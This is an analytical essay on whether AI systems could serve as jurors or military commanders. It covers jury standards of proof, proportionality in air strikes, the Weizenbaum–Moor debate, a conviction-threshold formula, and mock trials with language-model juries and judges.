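# AI systems as jurors or military commanders: whether moral decisions in courts and combat need human agents

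## What jurors and military commanders decide

A juror is a member of the public who decides with others whether an accused person is guilty of a crime. A military commander is an officer with authority over armed forces, whose job includes deciding whom those forces attack and which of their own members go into danger. Each holds a moral decision role, an office whose holder decides on behalf of others whether to condemn people, harm them or put them at risk. Whether an AI system could fill either role depends first on what the work involves, and one robbery trial and one air strike can illustrate most of it.

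### A robbery trial

Suppose the prosecution says that a Mr Smith punched a Mr Jones and took his suitcase. New Zealand judges can give the jury a written trail of questions for such a case, and the Courts of New Zealand's model for this offence, *Robbery (Section 234 Crimes Act 1961)*, has five. The jurors must decide whether they are sure that Smith (1) took the suitcase, (2) took it dishonestly, (3) had no "claim of right" (a genuine belief that the law entitled him to take it), (4) meant to deprive Jones of it permanently, and (5) punched or threatened Jones to get or keep it. Smith is guilty if the answer to every question is yes, and not guilty if any answer is no.

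The questions are laid out like a flow chart, and a clerk could check that the jurors had followed it. Answering them is harder. To decide what happened to the suitcase, jurors often have to decide whether Jones or Smith is telling the truth, and they are supposed to do that by watching them. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the handbook for English trial judges, quotes an appeal judge who called it fundamental that jurors assess a witness while she is giving evidence. For the same reason, jurors who watch a recorded interview do not normally keep the transcript. Smith's intentions are even harder to establish, because the jurors have to infer them from what he did and said.

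Some words in the questions also require an evaluation. One example is "dishonestly", which New Zealand and England treat differently. Under the New Zealand trail, Smith was not dishonest if he genuinely believed that Jones had consented, however silly the belief, so the jurors are still deciding a fact about his mind. In England the jury starts with his actual beliefs. It then decides, according to the legal publisher LexisNexis's summary of *Ivey v Genting Casinos*, whether his conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Smith need not have realised that it was. No witness can testify to the answer, and the jurors have to supply the standard themselves. According to *Ordinary Decent Honesty*, an essay on the legal concept, one purpose of putting such a standard of character into law is to make people reflect on how someone suitably attentive would act. "Reasonable"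 works in much the same way, for instance when Smith claims that he hit Jones in self-defence and the jury has to decide whether the force was reasonable.

Jurors must apply a demanding standard of proof. American judges tell them to convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt". English judges now mostly say that the jury must be "sure", and the Compendium treats the two as equivalent. Neither formula specifies a probability. McKeown (2022), in *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof*, recalls a survey in which Michael Zander asked people how probable guilt would have to be before they were sure. Three quarters of the members of the public wanted at least 90%, while 5% would have accepted less than 70%. They had not heard evidence or deliberated with other jurors, so the spread among real juries may well be narrower. Drawing on a newer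 survey, McKeown, Keane and Stares (2026), in *Are you sure?*, see a serious risk that jurors will instead set the standard too high, by taking "sure" to mean "absolutely certain", which hardly any prosecution could achieve. McKeown himself suggests explaining the standard in terms of kinds of doubt. Jurors could ignore far-fetched possibilities and trivial details, but would have to acquit if they had a doubt about a real possibility.

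The jurors then deliberate in private. In *AI is showing up in court cases*, the jury scholar Chakravarti stresses how much judges leave to this stage. Judges describe the standard of proof only briefly, so each jury must decide for itself what counts as a reasonable doubt and whether the evidence leaves one. In American criminal trials, every juror must agree to convict.

An earlier edition of the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2021) says that the state brings its case for decision by twelve people "chosen at random", while the judge ensures that the trial is fair and that the jury applies the law correctly to the facts it finds. The judge rules on which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law. The judge can stop the case if the prosecution's evidence is too weak, but that ruling concerns only whether there is enough evidence to go on, not whether the judge believes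 it. Accountability also differs, because judges give reasons for their rulings and a higher court can correct them, while a criminal jury normally announces its verdict without explaining it.

That silence also protects jury nullification. *The Semantics of Jury Nullification* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, adopts the legal scholar Nancy Marder's definition, under which jurors nullify when they choose not to follow the law as the judge gives it to them. The leading English precedent is Bushell's Case of 1670. A jury had refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of unlawful preaching, although the facts were hardly in dispute. The court fined each juror forty marks and imprisoned them until they paid. Edward Bushell refused to pay, and a higher court held that nobody may punish jurors for their verdict. English juries also used the power less openly in theft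 cases, by valuing stolen goods just below the sum that carried the death penalty. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, called this "pious perjury".

In *Sparf v. United States* (1895), the US Supreme Court held that jurors have no right to decide the law for themselves, but conceded that it could not stop them. The state cannot retry a person whom a jury has acquitted, and deliberations are secret. Jurors therefore have the power to nullify the law, but not the right. Justia's *A Fresh Look at Jury Nullification* (2017) defends nullification where the government enforces an unjust law, such as the law on fugitive slaves, or enforces a defensible law against someone whose conduct is beyond reproach. It treats many other acquittals as an abuse of the power, including those where the law is just and the defendant plainly guilty. Court procedure does not separate the two kinds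 of case, so whoever holds the power has to tell them apart.

### A planned air strike

Now suppose a commander is considering an air strike on an ammunition store at the edge of a village. The relevant rules belong to international humanitarian law, which governs how warring parties fight, and are set out mainly in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

The first rule is distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at the fighters and military objects. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, which a committee wrote in 2000 for the international tribunal on the wars in the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), quotes the treaty's definition of a military objective. The core of the definition is that an object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action.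 An ammunition store clearly meets this test, but the status of the people around it is less clear. A man unloading crates may be a soldier or a villager, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting can lawfully become a target.

The commander must also judge proportionality. Even a lawful target may not be attacked if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's account of a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, academic and government experts, is the fullest discussion of how commanders apply these words. In outline, staff officers estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure and what it would destroy. The commander estimates how losing the ammunition would affect the enemy, then decides whether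 the expected harm is excessive given that advantage. There is no common unit for comparing dead villagers with lost shells. Both estimates are also uncertain, so the commander may have to weigh a small gain that is nearly certain against a great harm that is unlikely.

The commander must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, such as using a smaller bomb or attacking at a different hour. The duty continues after take-off. A pilot who finds an unexpected crowd at the target has to reconsider and perhaps call off the attack, though Gisel's experts noted that pilots today do not always see what their bombs hit.

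Precautions can put the attacker's own people in danger. One of the experts illustrated this with NATO's decision to fly high over Kosovo in 1999. Suppose destroying a target would justify at most five civilian deaths. A low approach would cause five and endanger the pilot, while a high approach would cause seven and keep the pilot safe. This expert thought the commander could not justify the two extra deaths by counting the pilot's safety as part of the military advantage, despite holding that the safety of one's own forces is in general a relevant advantage. Many of the others would not count it in any pre-planned operation, because the surest way to keep the troops safe would be to cancel the operation. They also saw a perverse incentive, since a commander who sent more soldiers into danger could then accept more civilian deaths. Most did count it when troops are already under fire and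 need support. Whatever the right legal answer, a commander who chooses an altitude is also choosing how to divide the risk of death between the pilot and civilians.

Finally, the commander gives the order and answers for it, though few orders are one person's work. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that there is no single moral decision maker. They cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the strike itself. The treaty nevertheless requires commanders to ensure that their subordinates respect the law, and a separate doctrine of command responsibility covers crimes that subordinates commit.

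The usual standard for judging afterwards whether the commander got the comparison right is the "reasonable military commander". Gisel traces it to the same report to the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor. The prosecutor's committee accepted that officers differ in doctrine, combat experience and values, but expected many of them to agree when harm is clearly disproportionate. The tribunal's judges later based the test on a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who makes reasonable use of the available information. The test excludes hindsight, so if the staff had good grounds to think the village empty, the commander may have acted lawfully even though it was full.

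The test works best in cases that are clear without it. Military manuals offer examples such as bombarding a village because of a single sniper (disproportionate) or striking an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field (proportionate). Trained people disagree about the cases in between. Gisel's experts pointed to research in which people with military expertise reacted in radically different ways to similar scenarios, and some legal scholars object to letting soldiers set the standard. Judges have also disagreed. When Croatian forces shelled an area that included the apartment of the Serb leader Milan Martić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges found the risk to civilians excessive. The appeal judges faulted that finding because it was not based on a concrete assessment of the military advantage.

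Commanders have less time to deliberate under fire than when planning a strike. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a US colonel's example from Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters shoot from the roof of a small apartment building that may have families inside. The Americans can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the gunmen, or withdraw. Each option endangers different people, and van Diggelen and colleagues think the principles of distinction and proportionality give little guidance on which to choose.

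### Risk scores, language models and who decides

Two kinds of AI system matter for these roles. A statistical risk score comes from a formula that analysts fit to records of past cases. They choose an outcome to predict, such as failing to return to court after release on bail, and some facts about earlier defendants, such as age and previous convictions. A computer finds the weights with which those facts best predict the outcome, and the formula then gives each new defendant a score. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Unlike a risk score, which uses only the facts its designers chose, it can respond to anything that someone can put into words. A user can give it a trial transcript or an intelligence summary, for example, and ask for a verdict or a plan, with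 reasons, in ordinary prose.

Chakravarti notes that judges use risk tools to help decide on bail, that some are experimenting with AI to draft rulings, and that researchers have run simulations in which AI systems replace jurors. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, the existing rules of war still apply when a military force uses algorithms to select targets.

It matters whether an AI system supports a decision or is delegated one. In decision support, the system gives predictions, options or recommendations to a person who then decides. In delegation, the output takes effect without a person making a decision in that case. A bail score given to a judge is decision support. Chakravarti takes an example of pure delegation from the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge assesses the evidence, calculates a "guilt score" and can execute the defendant, all within 90 minutes.

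In weapons, the shift from carrying out a human's decision to making one can be gradual. Van Diggelen and colleagues start with a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision that the crew made at launch. Then they imagine a naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain ship's acoustic signature, and an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. The torpedo's crew chose the target, but whoever sent out the vessel chose only a description, which the machine has to interpret. The researchers want humans to make every moral decision, but they admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely.

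### The argument for human-only roles

The case against giving these offices to machines has a simple skeleton:

1. To be a juror or a commander, one needs a certain capacity.
2. AI systems lack that capacity.
3. So AI systems should not be jurors or commanders.

Writers differ on what the capacity is. It may be emotion, concern for the people whom the decision affects, the ability to take blame, or the fact that a juror could one day be a defendant. Each is the basis of a separate argument with its own evidence, and a reply to one may not answer the others. The conclusion concerns who holds the office, so it rules out delegating the decision to an AI system, but a person could accept it and still welcome a good deal of decision support.

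The first premise has two readings. On the outcome argument, the capacity matters because decisions turn out worse without it. A juror who dreads convicting an innocent man may look harder at weak evidence, and a commander troubled by the thought of killing villagers may keep searching for another way to hit the store. On the constitutive argument, an act is not fully a verdict or a command without the capacity, however good the result. Chief Justice Vaughan gave an early version of this argument in Bushell's Case, holding that jurors who return the right verdict without being assured of it by their own understanding have still broken their oath.

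Chakravarti makes two kinds of argument without distinguishing them. She writes that jurors must attend to the quality of their uncertainty and ask whether it calls for more discussion or shows that the evidence is insufficient, which could plausibly prevent mistakes. She also writes that a jury's decision symbolises a willingness to bear accountability for punishment, and reducing mistakes would not answer that argument.

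If an AI system's verdicts matched those of an excellent jury in every case, past and future, the outcome argument would give no reason to object to it, but the constitutive argument would be unaffected. Defenders of the constitutive argument therefore have to explain why a society should prefer real verdicts to imitations even if the imitations sent fewer innocent people to prison, and their explanation may not satisfy a man whom a real jury has wrongly convicted. The outcome argument, by contrast, depends on measurements that are hard to make. Courts have no independent record of who was really guilty, and it is not obvious what such a record would contain for "excessive" harm.

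## The difference between judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep some tasks, including judging, away from computers, however capable the computers become. He called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, in a passage that Moor (1979) criticized in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might sometimes get a case right, though "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

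John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He took Weizenbaum to be claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this, saying he had seen no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He argued instead that a computer cannot learn about the world the way someone who grows up among people does, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs.

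In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum argued from psychotherapy rather than from courts. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist that cured its patients. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as objects. One could say the same of a defendant convicted by a machine. But Weizenbaum presented his claim about patients as a belief and supported it mainly with an analogy to surgeons who end up seeing everyone as something to cut and sew, so it is a guess about how people would react.

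### Moor's reply

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought much of this dispute was about facts nobody yet had. He first asked whether computers make decisions at all, since a sceptic could say that a computer "decides" only in the sense that a coin toss does. His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored each possible position with a formula that weighted features of the board, and adjusted the weights over many games until it beat a champion. The program surveyed its options, evaluated them and selected one, which is what Moor meant by a decision in the broad sense. He did not think consciousness was necessary, because people make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

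A sceptic could also say that whoever uses the computer makes the real decision. Moor replied by separating the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but an election gives only one person at a time the power to make them. People can similarly give a computer the power to decide, and doing so does not show that the computer decides nothing. Moor wanted to keep the word "decision" partly because avoiding it would hide how much control people were handing over.

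He then argued that a computer's competence at any given kind of decision is an empirical matter. The main evidence is the computer's record and the justifications it offers, and how much each matters depends on how clear the standards for the decision are. When the standards are clear, one can score every decision as right or wrong. A bettor who keeps picking winning horses does not need to explain how, and a good explanation does little to make up for picking losers. Some decisions cannot be scored this way because their standards are fuzzy. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can check the professor's reasons for them. Most decisions fall between these extremes.

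Moor's example of a computer making decisions under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice. Experts disagreed about some treatments, so there was no definitive set of correct answers, but in an early evaluation they found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

He also classed judicial decisions as fuzzy, and so proposed to assess a computer judge by its reasons. Human juries are hard to assess this way, because a criminal jury normally gives no reasons. Whether Smith took the suitcase has a right answer, but the court cannot look it up, so observers also cannot check how often a particular jury is right. A machine that explained its verdicts would at least be easier to examine, though its verdicts would not necessarily be better.

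Moor also thought Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A computer never has a bacterial infection, but it may still be good at treating one. Weizenbaum had not made clear whether the unacceptable "bases" of a computer's decision were its internal workings or the reasons it gave. If he meant the reasons, a computer could conceivably give superb ones, from detailed precedents to a philosophical theory of justice. If he meant the workings, people routinely judge each other competent without knowing much about each other's internal workings. This seems a good answer to Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily", but it is less effective against someone who refuses to be judged by a thing with the wrong kind of internal workings, however good its reasons sound.

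Granting that a computer is competent, should it ever be kept from deciding? Moor considered three rules that sound sensible, and rejected each of them:

- *Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.* Nobody would want a computer to choose which shoe to put on first. But if computers diagnosed illness so much better than doctors that many more patients lived, the doctors' wish to decide would not be a good enough reason to stop them.
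- *Computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently.* Some factory work and long space flights are so dull or dangerous that sparing people may be worth a loss of competence.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.* Suppose that computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and that accidents soar whenever people take back the wheel. There would then be a strong case for removing the override.

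Moor concluded that people should use computers to decide wherever doing so best serves human goals. His only prohibition was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because these are the standards by which we assess computers and we have no further standards for assessing them. He thought this would not restrict computers much, since people rarely change their basic values. He worried more about responsibility. Nobody can sue a computer, so humans have to keep asking what it is competent to do and why it should do the job instead of a person, and economic pressure may tempt them to stop asking.

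One of his examples shows how easily people can overlook a value decision. A company announces that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff, but the computer has only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Someone else decided to lay off a fifth of the staff and to select them by seniority.

### Whether values can be kept out

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) disputes the prohibition in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, arguing that people cannot reserve the choice of values for themselves because values are intertwined with the way computers decide. The weak point in Moor's position is probably his phrase about "priorities". Nearly everyone agrees that the lives of pilots and villagers both matter, and that agreement may well be as stable as Moor supposed. But software that ranks altitudes for an air strike has to give the two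 some relative weight, and leaving the pilot out gives the pilot's life a weight of zero. Priorities among values come up in ordinary decisions like this one, as well as in the rare moments when a society reconsiders what it stands for.

*What machines shouldn't do* sets a much stricter limit than Moor did. It opposes letting machines make evaluations at all, on the grounds that they lack the necessary moral agency, that evaluating would put them in a position to change our values, and that contemporary AI cannot supply the considerations that justify an evaluation. The last claim is now hard to accept if it is about output, since anyone can ask a language model why a use of force was unreasonable and get a page of relevant considerations. It is more plausible if it means that those considerations did not produce the model's answer.

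Afrouzi (2024) develops an objection of this kind in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He imagines one universe in which a Martian can predict every ruling of a human judge, word for word, by tracking particles and forces, and another in which a "syntax monster" can do the same from statistical patterns in earlier texts. People make the two creatures judges. When one rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, Tom asks why. The Martian can only say that the arrangement of particles would have led a human judge to print this ruling, and the monster can only cite the frequency of strings of letters. Neither reply is an attempt to justify taking Tom's money. Afrouzi concludes that such rulings are defective as legal decisions even if every outcome is right, and that AI judges have the same defect because they too work by correlation. He has no such objection to using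 the monster as a market forecaster, since a human economist's forecast also rests on causes and correlations.

This is an almost purely constitutive argument, and much of its force comes from the setup. Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can offer nothing except statistics about text, but a language model asked about Tom's debt would talk about the contract. One could describe its answer as a product of correlations, but one could also describe a human judge's ruling as a product of brain chemistry, and Afrouzi accepts that the human ruling has a rationale as well as a cause. He therefore needs a reason, beyond the involvement of correlations, to think that the model's legal reasons play no part in its ruling.

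### Reckoning and prediction

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that computers lack judgment because of how they relate to the world. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called what they do "reckoning", meaning the manipulation of representations, often with enormous skill. He described judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone with judgment treats a representation as answerable to the thing it represents, and cares whether it is right. Smith borrowed the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. He thought that none of the approaches to AI then in use or under discussion would produce judgment.

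*What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, which also describes machine decisions as reckoning, points out that a map reduces the world to two dimensions and a few colours and symbols. Map readers usually know roughly what the map leaves out, but users of an AI system often cannot tell what the system has emphasised or omitted. Suppose a targeting database sorts everyone near the ammunition store into "fighter" and "civilian", and the man unloading crates turns out to be a villager working at gunpoint. An officer with judgment would see that what is happening to the man matters more than his label, while a system that only reckons would go on computing with whichever label he had.

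Smith's contrast is attractive but hard to test. A language model could also say that the label fits badly, and Smith would presumably reply that the model did not care whether this was true. If caring does not affect what a system does, its absence cannot make decisions worse, and only the constitutive argument is left. If it does have an effect, there should be cases in which systems that do not care go wrong, and researchers can look for them.

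In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay use "judgment" in a narrower sense. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank or where a convoy will be tomorrow. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible result would be, as a commander does when defining the mission and its limits. Machine learning has lowered the price of prediction. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgment more valuable in war.

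They also explain when a machine can take over entirely. If people can state in advance which action should follow from which prediction, a single act of judgment can govern thousands of cases. If too much depends on the details, someone has to judge again each time. Combining this with the supply of data gives them four kinds of task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgment** | Automate (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
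| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Whether targeting errors are failures of calculation or of judgment is debatable, because targeting involves both. Telling a tank from a bus is a prediction problem with a well-defined goal, but deciding whether the expected deaths of villagers are excessive is not. The division between people and machines may also be hard to maintain in practice. According to an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, a poor handoff between machines and humans will make it difficult to set boundaries or to contain the strategic effects of AI-supported tactical decisions.

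Language models complicate the scheme in a different way, because a set of payoffs no longer has to come from a person. Anyone can now ask a model how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth and may well get an answer, although Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that AI is of little help with political preferences and moral values. In Moor's terms, the dispute then moves from ability to power, since people still have to decide whether the model's answer should count.

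Combining these accounts gives a workable distinction: calculation means deriving an answer from data and from aims or weights that someone has already supplied, while judgment means deciding which aims and weights apply to the case and taking a stand on the result. Goldfarb and Lindsay's account covers the choice of weights, while Smith's is closer to taking a stand. A person can do either badly, and can choose weights carefully without standing behind a particular decision.

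### Whether command needs a different logic

Another argument is that machines fail at command regardless of any question about values. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that war requires abductive reasoning, that machine learning is inductive, and that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data and computing power would not help.

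Deduction applies a rule to a case. Induction goes from many cases to a general pattern. Abduction looks for the best explanation of something puzzling. *Awareness*, a paper on decision-making, describes abduction as reasoning from a small set of specific and significant facts, with doctors and detectives as examples. Suppose the sentries at the ammunition store vanish overnight. An inductive system might report that sentries usually leave when stores have moved. A good intelligence officer would also wonder whether the enemy wants the Americans to think the store has moved. Jurors reason similarly when they ask whether theft or an honest mistake better explains what Smith did with the suitcase. If Hunter and Bowen are right, their argument should therefore apply to courts as well.

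Pfaff (2026) draws the opposite lesson in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, arguing that AI systems are particularly valuable for supporting abduction. In his hypothetical example, sensors detect armoured vehicles spaced too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack, and a model flags the anomaly. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint, or that it is protecting something such as air defences, and the model searches radio signals and supply movements for signs of either. The soldiers propose the hypotheses here and the model helps test them, but Pfaff also expects machines to generate candidate explanations.

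Hunter and Bowen's claim may not hold for present language models. Their premise about training is roughly right, since developers fit these models to a vast number of past examples, but the way a system was built does not determine what kinds of reasoning it can do. A model that has learned from millions of written explanations can propose explanations for new observations, and if someone describes the missing sentries to it, it will probably include the trap among its suggestions. Moor could already point in 1979 to DENDRAL, a program that worked out which molecular structure best explained a set of laboratory measurements. It matched the best human experts on certain families of molecules, though it was no better than a novice on most of chemistry. DENDRAL did not learn from data as modern systems do, so it does not refute the claim about machine learning, but it does show that computers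 can do some abductive work. Hunter and Bowen submitted their article in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, and they were writing about "narrow" AI.

Their claim about what machine learning can never do therefore looks too strong, but a more modest version may still be true. Listing plausible explanations is easier than picking the right one, and a model may be biased toward explanations that resemble those in its training data. An enemy who knows this can try something new. Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly argue that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever adversary will change it. But human officers also expect the next war to resemble the last one, so the useful comparison is between officers' and models' records in unfamiliar situations.

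That comparison may be difficult to make. Pfaff notes that an operator can check the sensor data when a classifier labels an object as a tank, but nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work. Even afterwards, a failed plan may have been the best available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. In Moor's terms, the standards are clear for identifying a tank but fuzzy for evaluating a plan.

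### A threshold for conviction

Now set aside the problem of finding explanations and suppose that a machine, or a juror, has correctly worked out the probability that Smith is guilty. That still does not settle the verdict. Let p be the probability of guilt, and suppose that convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, while correct verdicts cost nothing. Convicting then has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and acquitting has an expected cost of p. Convicting is the better choice when p is greater than k(1 − p), which means when

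p > k/(k + 1).

With k = 10 the threshold is 0.909, and with k = 20 it is 0.952. If the probability of Smith's guilt is 0.93, he is convicted at the first threshold but acquitted at the second. The verdict changes at a k of about 13.3. Two jurors could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and the probability of his guilt, and still disagree about whether to convict him.

William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests a k of 10, if it is read as a ratio of costs. In Michael Zander's survey, the answers of most members of the public imply a k of 9 or more, but a few imply a k below about 2.3. These respondents may not have been thinking about costs, but anyone who convicts at a given probability, and accepts the formula's assumptions, is acting on some value of k.

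A legislature could fix the number for everyone, which would be open and would treat defendants alike. But if it chose 10, it would be announcing that the state is content to convict people who have a one in eleven chance of being innocent. One number also may not fit every charge. A wrongful conviction for murder is much worse than one for shoplifting, but so is a wrongful acquittal, and there is no reason the ratio between them should stay the same. If the ratio should vary with the details of the case, setting it is the kind of judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay say people cannot specify in advance.

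Moor's prohibition would presumably let a machine apply k but not choose it, since k expresses a priority between protecting the innocent and convicting the guilty. People can easily set k in a formula that takes it as an input, but a language model that reads the transcript and answers "guilty" has no such input. Its training has given it some threshold of evidence above which it tends to convict, and its developers may never have thought about where that threshold lies. Researchers could estimate it by gradually strengthening the evidence until the verdict flips, and a court could then decide whether to accept it. Without such a test, nobody would have chosen the standard on which Smith was convicted. Juries do not state their k either, but theirs comes from twelve people who have had to argue with one another about this defendant.

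The formula also assumes that a juror's doubt is a probability. A well-known kind of puzzle in legal philosophy casts doubt on this. A blurred recording shows ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attacking a guard while one stands aside, and nothing identifies the one who refused. The probability that any given prisoner took part is 0.99, well above both thresholds, but many people think that a jury could not properly convict him on that evidence alone. If the state prosecuted all hundred and juries applied either threshold, they would convict an innocent man.

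Some respond that a verdict needs evidence connected with this particular prisoner, such as a witness who saw him strike the guard, even if witnesses are wrong more than 1% of the time. Defenders of probability can reply that this favors the less reliable evidence, and that courts already rely on statistics when they accept DNA matches. They can also reply that 0.99 is the wrong number if investigators could have found better evidence and did not, but then they concede that a juror has to consider something besides the number. Two juries might both put Smith's guilt at 0.93, one after hearing every witness and finding a small inconsistency, the other because the only bystander never testified. The second jury might reasonably acquit, even with k at 10. Chakravarti's advice to attend to the quality of one's uncertainty and McKeown's proposal to distinguish real possibilities from far-fetched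 ones both make sense here.

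## Tests of AI systems as jurors and judges

On 24 October 2025, the University of North Carolina School of Law held a mock trial with three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, as the jury. The school's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case. Henry Justus, a fictional 17-year-old Black student, was accused of helping to rob Victor Fehler, a 15-year-old white schoolmate. Another student had demanded the money. Fehler testified that Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare, and that he would have had a chance to run if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about a robbery. The verdict depended mostly on what Justus intended.

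Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script. A librarian converted their speech to text and fed it to the models during the trial, so the models received the words but not the faces or voices. The models then deliberated over several rounds. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude argued for acquittal from the start, saying that presence and an ambiguous reaction do not prove shared intent. Grok was "torn". According to Cade, in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, the models took nearly 13 minutes to agree on "not guilty", and ChatGPT changed its position after receiving the others' responses.

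Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial and presided over it, had defended the real teenager behind the story. A judge quickly convicted that teenager, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. A single trial cannot show whether the models avoided a racially biased mistake or missed something a person in the room would have seen. Nobody knows independently what the real teenager intended. The models heard a performance of a fictionalised version rather than the evidence the judge heard, and no human jury watched the same performance. One run also does not show how often the same models would acquit. With a slightly different prompt, ChatGPT might have persuaded the others. Kennedy said that real trials of this case would produce a guilty verdict "a number of times", but this is an experienced lawyer's estimate, not a measurement.

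The event was more informative about how the models reasoned. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that followed, noticed that models reported confidence scores of around 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If 0.55 was a probability of guilt, the models should have acquitted. Under the threshold formula p > k/(k + 1), it would justify a conviction only for someone who thought convicting an innocent person was at most about 1.2 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Kotzen suspected that the models might not understand the standard they were applying. The mismatch gives some support to that suspicion, although a human juror can also be undecided halfway through deliberation.

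Eisha Jain, a law professor on the same panel, said that real jurors draw on their own lives, such as how they made decisions at 15. She also doubted that the models would raise nullification or the question of why the case was in a criminal court at all. The trial did not test this, since the models found the evidence too weak to convict. A better test would use a plainly guilty defendant and a law that many people consider unjust.

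Eric Muller, another law professor who watched the trial, worried about how developers would respond to such criticisms. In *Law School Tests Trial With Jury Made Up of ChatGPT*, Landymore quotes Muller's prediction that they would give the models backstories to make up for their lack of experience and a video feed for reading body language. Objections to AI jurors that rest on a missing feature may therefore no longer apply once developers add it.

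Kennedy himself opposes AI jurors in criminal cases because people want and need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. That reason does not depend on how accurate the models are. But he also pointed out that most American defendants accept a plea bargain and never get a jury, so their alternative to an AI trial may be no trial.

### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of a case at a time. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment designed by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case from the Yugoslavia tribunal. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Someone who attends only to the law should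 respond to the precedent and ignore how the defendant is portrayed.

OpenAI's GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, much like the law students in the same experiment. The federal judges did roughly the opposite. The defendant's portrayal influenced them, and precedent had less effect. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, with only about eight per version, so chance could account for much of their pattern. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the defendant's character as influencing the judges "at the margins".

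Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, infers that this formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". That goes beyond the evidence, because the tendency could equally come from training, which developers can change while keeping the architecture.

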